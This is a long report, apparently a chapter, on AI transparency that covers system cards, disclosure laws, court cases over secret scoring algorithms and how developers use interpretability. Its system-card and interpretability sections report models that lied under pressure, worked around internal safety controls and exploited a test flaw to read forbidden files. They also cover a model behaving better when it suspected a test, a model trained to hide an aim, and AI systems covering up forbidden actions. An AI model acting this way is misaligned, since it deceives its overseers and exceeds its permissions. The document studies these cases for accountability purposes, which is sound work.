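The Index rewards disclosure without establishing whether it is true, so a company that understated its carbon emissions by half would earn the same point as one that measured them properly. Every question also counts equally, so paying outsiders to find bugs counts as much as describing the training data, and a company that wanted a better score would start with the easiest questions. Companies that write their own reports score considerably higher, which suggests that the Index partly measures willingness to fill in a long form.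 That can't be all it measures, because OpenAI submitted its own report and Anthropic did not, yet the researchers found that Anthropic disclosed nearly everything OpenAI did and more.

These objections limit what a score means, but they don't make it worthless. A specific public statement gives journalists, litigants and former employees something to disprove. Three of the 100 questions also cover whether the company has published the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat its tests. A high score therefore shows that a company has opened itself to outside checks, which others still have to carry out.

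### System cards in 2026

The documents for the most advanced models have grown far beyond the original one or two pages. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is 319 pages long. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, a reviewer who works through each of these cards admitted to skipping parts of it. The card for Claude Fable 5.1, released that September, is about a third shorter. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, from the same month, has about 28,000 words, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a site that condenses the documents of 28 models from nine developers into trading cards. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, was eight pages long.

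The number of pages given to each topic is better evidence of whom a document serves than its total length. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic gives about 49 pages to alignment (whether the model behaves as intended), 40 to capabilities, 31 to catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons, and 27 to the model's own possible welfare. Standard tests of social bias get about three pages. The training data gets one paragraph, which describes "a proprietary mix" of public web pages, other datasets and text generated by models. The table of contents has no section on energy use or effects on employment. *Behold Mythos!* reviewed the June models and listed the number of parameters, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. The Index found much the same gaps.

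The information Anthropic does include is often unflattering. It reports that the new model was less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors and more often followed instructions to say things it knew to be false when the harm seemed low. In rare cases, the model worked around safety controls inside the company. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. This information is most useful to other developers, safety researchers, officials, and businesses deciding how much freedom to give the model.

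Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house and describes the outside ones in its own document. On automated AI research, it reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, reached findings consistent with Anthropic's own low estimate of the risk. Another outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic disclosed the incident and itself rated the severity as low. The alignment chapter also includes Claude's review of the assessment, though Claude is the model family being assessed.

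A developer can misreport an outside evaluator's findings without any bad intent. Anthropic published its card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The next day, it corrected its summary of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside evaluator, because it had not used the latest version of the group's report. That day it also removed a quotation it had attributed to the wrong model. The change log showed both corrections. If Eleos had published its own text alongside the card, readers would not have had to rely on Anthropic's summary.

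Timing matters to customers, who may build on a model within hours of its release. Google's customers had no model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro for at least a week. Anthropic has been faster. It released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and within two days Mowshowitz had reviewed the system card section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Most readers probably learn what a system card says from such reviews. Few people will read hundreds of pages, but if a handful of experts do so in public, a developer can't count on an awkward result deep in the document going unnoticed.

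### What the law gives to whom

Until recently, developers published these documents voluntarily. The European Union and California now require some of them, and the rules give different audiences different information.

| Rule | The public | Business customers | The authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Summary of the training content | Documentation of the model's abilities and limits | Technical documentation, on request |
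| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Shortened versions, where needed to deal with serious risks | No separate right | Full safety framework and a report on each model |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | No separate right | Summaries of risks from internal use; reports of serious incidents |
| California's AB 2013 | High-level summary of the training data | No separate right | No separate right |

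Article 53 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Developers must provide the most information to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, less to companies that build the model into their own products, and only the training summary to everyone else. They can show that they comply by following the voluntary code of practice. The code's standard documentation form marks each item as meant for the AI Office, national authorities or the companies building on the model, and only encourages developers to consider publishing some of it. Another chapter of the code covers the most powerful models, whose developers must send the AI Office a detailed safety report.

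SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives the public more information. A large developer must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks and, by the time it releases a new model, a summary of its risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators took part. It may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which partly provides the check on truth that the Transparency Index lacks. Reports on serious incidents and on models used only inside the company go to the state's emergency office and are exempt from public records requests.

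These laws have changed some behaviour. Anthropic has written a compliance framework for the Californian and European rules and engages its outside evaluators under it. Companies that signed the European code scored slightly higher on the Transparency Index than those that did not, although companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

None of the four rules covers the refused applicant's case, because the vendor's scoring model is neither general-purpose nor generative and is far too small for SB 53. If the vendor had built its software on a general-purpose model, the vendor would receive the documentation for business customers, the bank might see what the vendor chose to pass on, and the applicant would get a summary of web pages unrelated to the loan. Individual rights to an explanation come from other laws.

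### Training data and the choices behind it

The training-data rules are meant to inform the public. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to summarise their training data under twelve headings, including whether it contains copyrighted or personal material and how they acquired and cleaned it. The European template is more specific, requiring developers to name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the internet domains they copied from, ranked by the amount of content taken, with a shorter list for small companies. Developers need to reveal very little about privately licensed data.

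Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, finds the early results of these mandates "broad and vague". In its Californian disclosure, OpenAI states that its data came from public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, human labellers and users. A novelist can't learn from this whether OpenAI copied her books, and no one can use it to compare how different developers' data might disadvantage particular groups.

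Orr's main objection is that even a complete list would hide the choices that matter. A list shows what a dataset contains but not why the developer included it or what the developer rejected. The large developers, for instance, do not reveal how their own web crawlers find and prioritise pages. Orr cites research suggesting that such settings can favour older, well-connected, English-language sites run by institutions. He adds that documentation written afterwards makes a messy series of decisions look tidy, so outsiders never see the points at which someone could have objected.

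This argument works well for bias, because a community whose language barely appears in the data needs to know that a filter removed it and which rule the filter applied. It is weaker for copyright and privacy, where people need to know what the data contains. An author who finds her publisher's website on a European list has grounds for a claim whatever the developer's reasons for copying it. Requiring developers to explain their reasons would also bring back the problem with loan explanations, where the company chooses which reason to give. Records made at the time, such as the filter's settings and the results of rejected versions, would be harder to alter afterwards to make the company look better.

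Developers disclose so little partly because they fear lawsuits. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled a copyright case over its training data for $1.5 billion. A detailed list of sources could invite more such claims. That risk gives the company a reason to withhold the list, but it hardly justifies doing so to the people whose work the company copied.

Trade secrecy is a better justification. How a developer chooses and cleans data affects how good its model is, so a rival would benefit from the details. xAI challenged AB 2013, arguing that the law violates the US Constitution by taking its trade secrets and compelling it to speak. A federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing. A company can disclose nearly everything on the Index's list and stay in business, as IBM did with its score of 95, though IBM does not compete to build the most capable model.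 The secrecy argument is much stronger for a cleaning method than for the fact that a dataset contains medical records.

Safety is a third reason for developers to withhold information, since details of a model's safeguards could help attackers. For example, the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is redacted, and as with other secrets, readers can't tell whom each redaction protects.

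### Different documents for different readers

In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that companies should write separate documents for different readers, drawing on long experience with companies' reports on climate and human rights. Investors need to know about financial risks, governments about effects on society, civil society groups about effects on people, and researchers about safety. Benchmark scores may help a researcher or a customer but mean little to an investor. They propose that companies start from the decision each reader has to make and disclose whatever could change it, on a regular schedule and in a form that allows comparison between companies.

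Wallace and Allison-Hope both have a professional interest in the idea. Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, which has drafted recommendations for this kind of disclosure, and Allison-Hope is a consultant whose clients include the Partnership. They acknowledge these ties. They also write that much of their work focuses on investors, the readers companies already have the strongest reason to satisfy.

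Mitchell and colleagues meant the model card, one short document, to serve seven kinds of reader, but studies of model cards show that developers filled in the section that other engineers wanted. A separate page for affected people, with error rates by group and an address for complaints, would at least be harder to leave blank without anyone noticing. Someone would still have to require vendors to write it, because refused applicants cannot force them to.

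Producing more tailored versions also gives a company more freedom to decide who learns what, and readers of one version may not know what another contains. Making every version public unless there is a specific reason not to would help guard against this, since tailoring could then make documents easier to read without restricting who can read them.

In August 2026, US officials went through their framework for evaluating AI models with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, but declined to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework it reviewed today*). There may be security reasons for keeping the framework from foreign governments or criminals. But the usual argument for keeping a test secret is that those taking it might prepare for it, and the officials showed this one to the companies whose models it evaluates.

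## Court cases and compliance studies: what affected people obtain

Someone who gets no useful answer from a company can complain to a regulator or sue. Lawsuits also record what companies and public bodies say when they refuse to explain a score. In the best-known American and European cases, several people won, but few of them got the explanation they asked for.

### Two American challenges to secret scores

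In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis challenged the use of risk scores in his sentencing before the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Prosecutors believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge then received a report with scores from COMPAS, a system that predicts reoffending, which rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor urged the judge to use them anyway. The judge cited them in ruling out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

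Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he couldn't check whether his COMPAS score was accurate, because Northpointe, the tool's developer, treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret. His expert witness added that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed with Loomis that the scores did not show how COMPAS had used the information about him, but ruled against him. He could see the scores, and he could correct the 21 questions and answers about his record, such as the one listing 12 previous arrests. Northpointe had also explained in its guide for practitioners that the scores depended largely on criminal history. The sentencing judge had said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

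Loomis did not get the COMPAS weights or a new hearing. Any report containing COMPAS scores must now include warnings to judges that the weights are secret, that nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, that some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk, and that such tools need constant monitoring. Judges also must not treat the score as the deciding factor.

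The weakness of this ruling is that defendants can check the inputs but not how they affect the score. A defendant can show that one of the 12 arrests belonged to somebody else, but can't find out whether removing it would lower the score from 8 to 7 or leave it unchanged. The warnings give a judge reasons to doubt the score but don't show how far to adjust it for a particular defendant. Even a proven error may not lead to a new sentence if the judge can say afterwards that the score made no difference.

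The following year, a federal judge in the Southern District of Texas took a very different view of secrecy in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). Houston's schools rated many teachers with software from the company SAS that compared their pupils' progress in standardised tests with the state average. The school district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract. Nine teachers and a union with more than 6,100 members sued.

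The district itself could not explain the scores, because SAS kept its method secret from the district too, and the district never audited the results. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access to the code than any teacher had. When someone found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it, because SAS would have to repeat the analysis for every teacher at the district's expense, and other teachers' scores might change. Even a small error could move a teacher into or out of the lowest category, which included a score of −2.01 but not −1.99.

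The district argued that the teachers' constitutional right to a fair procedure did not entitle them to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. The judge agreed, but said the district could not violate its employees' rights to protect those secrets. If a public body can't combine a secret algorithm with a fair procedure, the judge reasoned, the remedy is to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact". The judge relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed.

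The judge rejected the teachers' claim that the scores were irrational, partly because one of their own experts had conceded that the scores were correlated with effectiveness, at least as tests measure it. The judge allowed their claim about fair procedure to go to trial, but the district settled first. It paid $237,000 in legal fees and agreed not to dismiss anyone because of "unverifiable" scores, according to Loewus (2017), in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement ended such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

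The teachers never learned how SAS had calculated their scores, but they could no longer lose their jobs because of those scores, which probably mattered more to most of them than an explanation.

The two courts disagreed more about how much the score had mattered than about secrecy. In Wisconsin, the score was one factor among several. Houston's lawyers argued the same, but the judge did not believe them because the district had set a target for removing teachers with low scores. Few institutions leave such clear evidence of how much they rely on a score. The Houston ruling also rests on a constitutional right that binds only public bodies, so it wouldn't help our applicant against a private bank.

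### The Uber and Ola drivers

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to private companies. Article 15 lets people ask an organisation for the data it holds on them and for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Article 22 restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means. Where it allows such decisions, people can usually demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

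A group of drivers in Britain used these rights against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, whose European data operations fall under Dutch jurisdiction. Uber had accused six drivers of fraud or other harmful activity and deactivated their accounts. When they asked for details, Uber sent a general description of the personal data involved, according to the case summary in WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Drivers also asked how Uber matched them with passengers and set fares, and asked Ola about the "fraud probability score" and "earning profile" it kept on them.

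The Amsterdam Court of Appeal granted most of the requests in three rulings on 4 April 2023. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the rulings, explains that the companies had to provide the factors behind a decision and their relative weight "at an aggregated level", in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. This is much more than Loomis got, but less than the formula.

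The companies replied that disclosure would expose trade secrets. They also argued that telling drivers about fraud allegations would undermine security, according to Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* (the rulings were about access to data, not employment). Without denying that the companies had secrets, the court found that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, because the companies could protect those secrets and still give partial information.

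Drivers who won in court did not necessarily receive the information they sought. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 the court found that Uber had failed to comply and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. That part of the dispute concerned two drivers, from Portugal and the United Kingdom. At €4,000 a day, a year of non-compliance would cost €1.46 million, and a company of Uber's size might well prefer paying that to revealing how it detects fraud.

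The court also held that the right to an explanation covers only fully automated decisions, a limit that Metikoš criticises. The wording of Article 15 allows a broader reading, and the Austrian data-protection authority had adopted one in 2020. On the narrow reading, a company can avoid explaining its algorithm by having an employee approve the result.

Whether that works depends on how closely courts examine the employee's role, and accounts of the Uber ruling conflict on this point. Eurofound reports that the court dismissed Uber's human reviews as merely symbolic, whereas WageIndicator reports that it found meaningful human intervention in every case. Eurofound's account fits the later penalties better, since they concerned automated dismissals. Even in WageIndicator's account, Uber had to hand over the personal data behind each deactivation so that the driver could check it, because the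 right to see one's data applies whether a person or software made the decision.

### Credit scores before the EU's highest court

In lending, the company that calculates a credit score is often not the one that refuses the loan. The EU's highest court dealt with this in a December 2023 case involving SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked SCHUFA for an explanation, it disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weights secret. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

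If the court had accepted that argument, nobody would have owed the applicant a proper explanation. The bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA would not have needed to. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This closes part of the gap in the Amsterdam rulings, because a scoring company can no longer avoid the duty to explain by pointing to a loan officer who almost always follows the score. German judges still had to apply the test to the facts, with wide discretion over what counts as "strongly".

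In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data-protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. The company went to court, claiming that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had.

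The company had given CK only a score and a statement that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. The score it sent her showed very good credit standing, although the operator had refused her a contract costing ten euros a month. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, and the ruling became final. When she asked the City of Vienna to enforce it, the city refused on the ground that the company had already done enough, although the company had sent her nothing since the ruling.

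CK went to court again, and the judges in Vienna appointed an expert. The expert thought the company owed her the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value. The expert also thought the company should give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify this information. The judges then asked the EU court how much of this the GDPR required.

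The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A company can't satisfy this by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because most people could not understand either. It also can't refuse because its system is too complicated to explain. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person the extent to which different data would have led to a different result. It also held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how the score it had sent CK could differ so much from the one used in the decision about her.

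The words "actually applied" may be the most useful part of the judgment. A post-hoc explanation that only approximates the model, or comes from a method the company chose because its results are hard to dispute, arguably doesn't describe what the company applied. The suggestion about different data gives companies more leeway, because it amounts to accepting a counterfactual explanation, and for most refusals a lender can choose among many true counterfactuals.

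The court ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the court ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

The Viennese judges had asked the court whether CK must be able to verify for herself that an explanation was accurate, since a company could otherwise supply a false one. The court gave her no general right to do this. An authority that receives the secret information can check the explanation against it for her, if it has the staff and makes the effort. The judgment also only returned the case to Vienna, more than five years after she had first won. The Houston teachers and the Uber drivers had unions behind them,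 but few people would fight this long on their own over a phone contract.

### Lawyers try to use the explanations

Existing explanation methods may not meet the standard these courts have set. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed several methods to GDPR experts. They approached about thirty, of whom nine completed a questionnaire, and they held six follow-up interviews. In the questionnaire, each expert played the in-house legal consultant of a bank whose model had refused a customer a loan. Each saw a SHAP chart of how the model worked overall and two of three explanations of the refusal: a SHAP chart, a pair of counterfactuals, and a set of if-then rules.

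The experts generally found the explanations incomplete and hard to understand. One interviewee said they were unclear "even [to] me, who has read a paper or two". The overall SHAP chart did worst, because it contained nothing about the customer. The experts disagreed about the others, and State and colleagues could not name any method that complied with the GDPR.

A small majority of the experts thought counterfactuals would help a customer contest a decision, but most did not think they would show whether the decision was lawful and fair. One expert wrote that a counterfactual seemed "great to make a customer happy", because it told them how to improve their chances, but could not see how anyone would use it to assess discrimination. This is a problem for the EU court's suggestion of counterfactuals in CK's case, because the court held that the main purpose of the explanation is to let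 people contest the decision.

Several of the experts felt that the explanations lacked a justification, meaning the bank's grounds for considering the decision lawful. One interviewee observed that most explanations do not contain the arguments a person would want to make. Engineers can't supply a justification by improving SHAP, because it depends on the bank's policy and not on the model.

In the questionnaires, the experts expressed almost no concern about conflicts of interest between the bank and its customers, possibly because State and colleagues had asked them to act as the bank's own advisers and assumed that the bank's explanations were truthful. In the interviews, where the experts could also speak for themselves, one saw "conflicts in many dimensions" and another called the intellectual-property argument "very instrumental". There were too few participants to show what lawyers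 in general think. But if specialists in this area struggled with the explanations, a refused applicant would probably do no better.

### American refusal notices

Applicants for credit in the United States don't have to sue to learn why they were refused. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules require lenders to send refusal notices, and this duty remained in force after the CFPB withdrew guidance in 2025. The reasons must be specific and describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, whether it used a simple points table or a neural network.

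Within those limits, the lender has a good deal of choice. The official commentary on the rules advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and it does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. It also allows more than one method of selecting the reasons. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. The two methods can produce different reasons, such as income and debt in the earlier example of the two comparison groups. A bank can therefore decide in advance which kind of reason its customers will receive and still comply with the law.

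Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan criticised this discretion in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). In both kinds of explanation, the lender chooses a few factors to include and leaves out the rest. To choose well on the applicant's behalf, it would have to know which changes are realistic for that person. For example, "Increase your income" is poor advice for someone who could do so only by changing jobs, if the model also rewards years in the same job. But a lender could learn such things only by collecting more information about its applicants' lives. Barocas and colleagues see a dilemma, because leaving the choice to the lender gives it power over the applicant, but making the choice more helpful requires the lender to intrude further.

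The American system still has the advantage of being faster than the European one. Every refused applicant can get a notice within weeks, while CK was still in court after more than five years. A short reason that arrives in time to correct an error in a credit file may help most people more than a right to a full explanation that they would have to go to court to enforce.

### Rules that depend on the company's own judgment

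Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit each year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes and ethnic groups across many decisions, but it does not explain any individual rejection.

Lucas Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (about 5%) and 13 notices to candidates (about 3%). They could not conclude that the other employers were breaking the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides whether its tool does. An employer that decides its human recruiters make the final decision publishes nothing, and outsiders cannot distinguish it from one that uses no such tool or one that ignores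 the law.

This discretion undermines the law's purpose, because the employers with the worst results have the strongest reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them. Their silence doesn't count against them, because job applicants can't tell what it means.

The city relied heavily on complaints to enforce the law, but candidates who never receive a notice have little basis for a complaint. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases using publicly available information.

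As written, the EU's AI Act leaves deployers less discretion. It classifies some uses of AI, including credit scoring and recruitment, as high-risk. Under Article 13, the developer of a high-risk system must give deployers instructions that cover its purpose, accuracy, known risks and limits and, where applicable, the information they need to interpret and explain its output. Under Article 86, people significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on such a system can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

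Together, these two articles could require the vendor in our loan case to inform the bank, and the bank to answer the applicant. Article 86 also does not require the decision to be fully automated, which would close the gap Metikoš found in the Amsterdam rulings. When he wrote in 2023, the European Commission's draft gave affected people no right to an explanation. Still, the applicant's right is against the bank, which can only pass on what the vendor has told it. Article 13 does not entitle the applicant to the vendor's instructions.

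Under the original Act, both articles were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems, including Article 13, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as lending and hiring. The proposal did not list Article 86, but it would also delay the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and the Article 86 right to an explanation is hard to use without them.

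### Gaming and other people's data

Companies have two better arguments against full disclosure than the bare claim of a trade secret. One is that people would use the information to cheat or to copy the system. State and colleagues identified reverse engineering as the main technical risk of explanations, and with a simple model the risk is real. Take the bank that scores applicants as 2 × income − 3 × debt, and suppose that it tells each of them their exact score. One applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 10 and a score of 30. Another has an income of 50, a debt of 8 and a score of 76. If they compare letters, they can write

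30*a* + 10*b* = 30 and 50*a* + 8*b* = 76,

which gives *a* = 2 and *b* = −3, the bank's whole rule. For a weighted sum of 20 inputs they would generally need 20 letters, which a rival or a website for borrowers could easily collect.

The calculation works because the letters contain exact scores. It would fail if the letters gave only the main factors and their rough importance, which is close to what the Amsterdam court ordered. So the risk of copying is an argument for rounding the numbers, and perhaps for withholding the pass mark, but not for withholding the reasons.

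How much cheating to expect from disclosure depends on what the system measures. COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, and nobody can reduce their past arrests by learning how much they count, so the argument for secrecy is very weak in Loomis's case. A borrower who pays off debt to get a better score has become a safer borrower. Fraud detection is the strongest case for secrecy, as it was with the car-insurance claims, but a driver who has lost an account needs to know which trips looked suspicious in order to dispute the accusation. Uber could identify those trips without publishing its general rules for finding them.

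The other argument, privacy, is harder to answer. A person often can't check a score without seeing other people's. The expert in Vienna wanted CK to have a year's worth of other people's scores. In Houston, a change to one teacher's result could alter all the others, so no teacher could verify a score without the data behind every teacher's score. Anyone who suspects discrimination also needs other people's data to check. Removing names helps, but someone's age, address and payment history may be enough to identify them.

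An examiner bound to confidentiality could look at the files instead. European data-protection authorities can demand any information they need for their work, and their staff have a duty of secrecy even after they leave. In trade-secret litigation, EU law also lets courts restrict documents to a small group that includes at least one person from each side and their lawyers. The judges in Vienna asked whether an authority or a court could do this kind of checking for CK. American courts can limit access in similar ways, and the Houston teachers' expert saw material that the teachers could not. The expert still couldn't reproduce the scores, which suggests that partial access to the code, without all the data and the vendor's decision rules, may not be enough even for a specialist.

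## Company records: what AI developers use interpretability for

Outsiders who want to examine the most advanced language models usually see only what the models write, whereas the Houston teachers' expert saw at least part of the code. Nearly everything outsiders know about interpretability inside AI companies therefore comes from the companies' own papers, system cards and announcements. These records are biased, because a company would rather publish a tool that caught a dangerous fault than one that raised its subscription income. They are more useful for learning who receives the results, which the companies often state openly.

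### Five uses

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues discuss using interpretability to monitor, audit and control models. Several of these researchers worked at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Developers' records show five main uses, and the table gives the usual arrangement for each.

| Use | Who sees the result | Who decides what to do about it |
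|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in training | The developer's researchers, sometimes with a supplier | The researchers who run the training |
| Checking for hidden aims before release | The developer's researchers; the public reads a summary in the system card | The developer's management |
| Monitoring a model in use | The developer's safety and security staff | The same staff |
| Steering behaviour | The developer's researchers; users notice only how the model behaves | The developer |
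| Selling tools | The paying customer | The paying customer |

AI developers use interpretability to find faults in training, much as ordinary firms use SHAP to debug their models, but on a far larger scale. For example, a model may learn to flatter people from a small fraction of its training examples. A researcher who can locate the internal activity behind the flattery has a better chance of finding and removing those examples.

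A model may behave better in pre-release checks if it recognises that it is being tested. In the 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes how Anthropic handled this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model did well in tests for misaligned behaviour, but it sometimes remarked that the situation looked like a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to that suspicion, the model misbehaved more often, so its original answers alone would have made it seem safer than it was.

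Access to a model's weights and training data makes a great difference to this kind of check. In an experiment published in March 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, as a customer can, failed. Four teams is a tiny sample, and the training data may have helped as much as the weights did, but outsiders normally have neither.

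Monitoring continues after training. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring, including automated readings of a model's internal activity, with the company's own staff responding to what the system finds. A state authority may hear about a serious incident later, but it doesn't see the alerts.

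Steering means changing a model's behaviour by directly adjusting its internal activity. Researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity that go with a particular concept, and turn them up or down. Not every feature has much effect, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) presented research on using features' connections to later parts of the network to predict which ones do. In 2024, Anthropic demonstrated steering to the public by turning up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which made Claude mention the bridge in answers on almost any subject. That demonstration was harmless, but a feature for a brand of car would presumably work the same way, and a user would find it hard to tell a commercial adjustment from a safety one.

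### Anthropic's change of priorities

For years Anthropic's interpretability team tried to explain completely how neural networks work, by breaking them into components that people can understand and describing how those components interact. Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted over the past year towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

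Giving a complete account of a model's internal activity has proved difficult. Translating that activity into readable text has gone better, and Anthropic now runs monitors in production that build on tools for doing this. Anthropic's team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

One of several reasons Lindsey gives for the change is that the written reasoning of the newest models may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers can respond by looking inside the model, but an outside evaluator who has transcripts and no weights can't. This trend therefore makes outsiders more dependent on developers, even as it makes interpretability more valuable to developers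 themselves. AISI also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

Developers also use interpretability to investigate incidents. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, and Anthropic wants to be able to explain the causes in terms the public can understand. The public benefits from such explanations, but they are the company's interpretation of evidence that only the company can inspect.

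Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, and how it measures progress by results on testable tasks.

Both decisions seem reasonable, because a perfect theory that arrives in 2035 won't help anyone deal with a model that attacks a hospital's network next spring. But the change affects who can use the results. A published account of how neural networks represent deception would help anyone with a model to examine, including a regulator or a rival. Anthropic uses a monitor for Claude on its own model, so other people benefit only through Anthropic's decisions.

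Tools that produce text can also mislead. Anthropic's activation oracles are language models, so they can write a fluent but wrong account of another model's activity. In the chatbot experiments, people rated the justifications for right and wrong answers almost identically. Anthropic's researchers know far more than those participants did and can check an oracle's account against other methods, but the data scientists Kaur and colleagues studied were also experts, and some explained away a planted fault.

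### Goodfire inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four independent assessors that will work within the company. One is the interpretability start-up Goodfire, whose technology is meant to find out why AI models behave as they do. The other three, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, will examine OpenAI's models, tests and monitors. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised.

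Goodfire's researchers will use the company's platform to analyse what happens inside OpenAI's models. OpenAI says the main objective is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", and the primary audience is its own researchers, who will use the findings to make safety improvements. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

This brief is unusual for an independent assessor, though it would be ordinary for a supplier. An assessor normally writes mainly for someone who has to decide whether to believe the company. Here the main reader is the company itself, which also decides what to change.

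Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. That is a fair inference from OpenAI's description, though not a report of payment. Transluce has said publicly that it is taking no payment from OpenAI.

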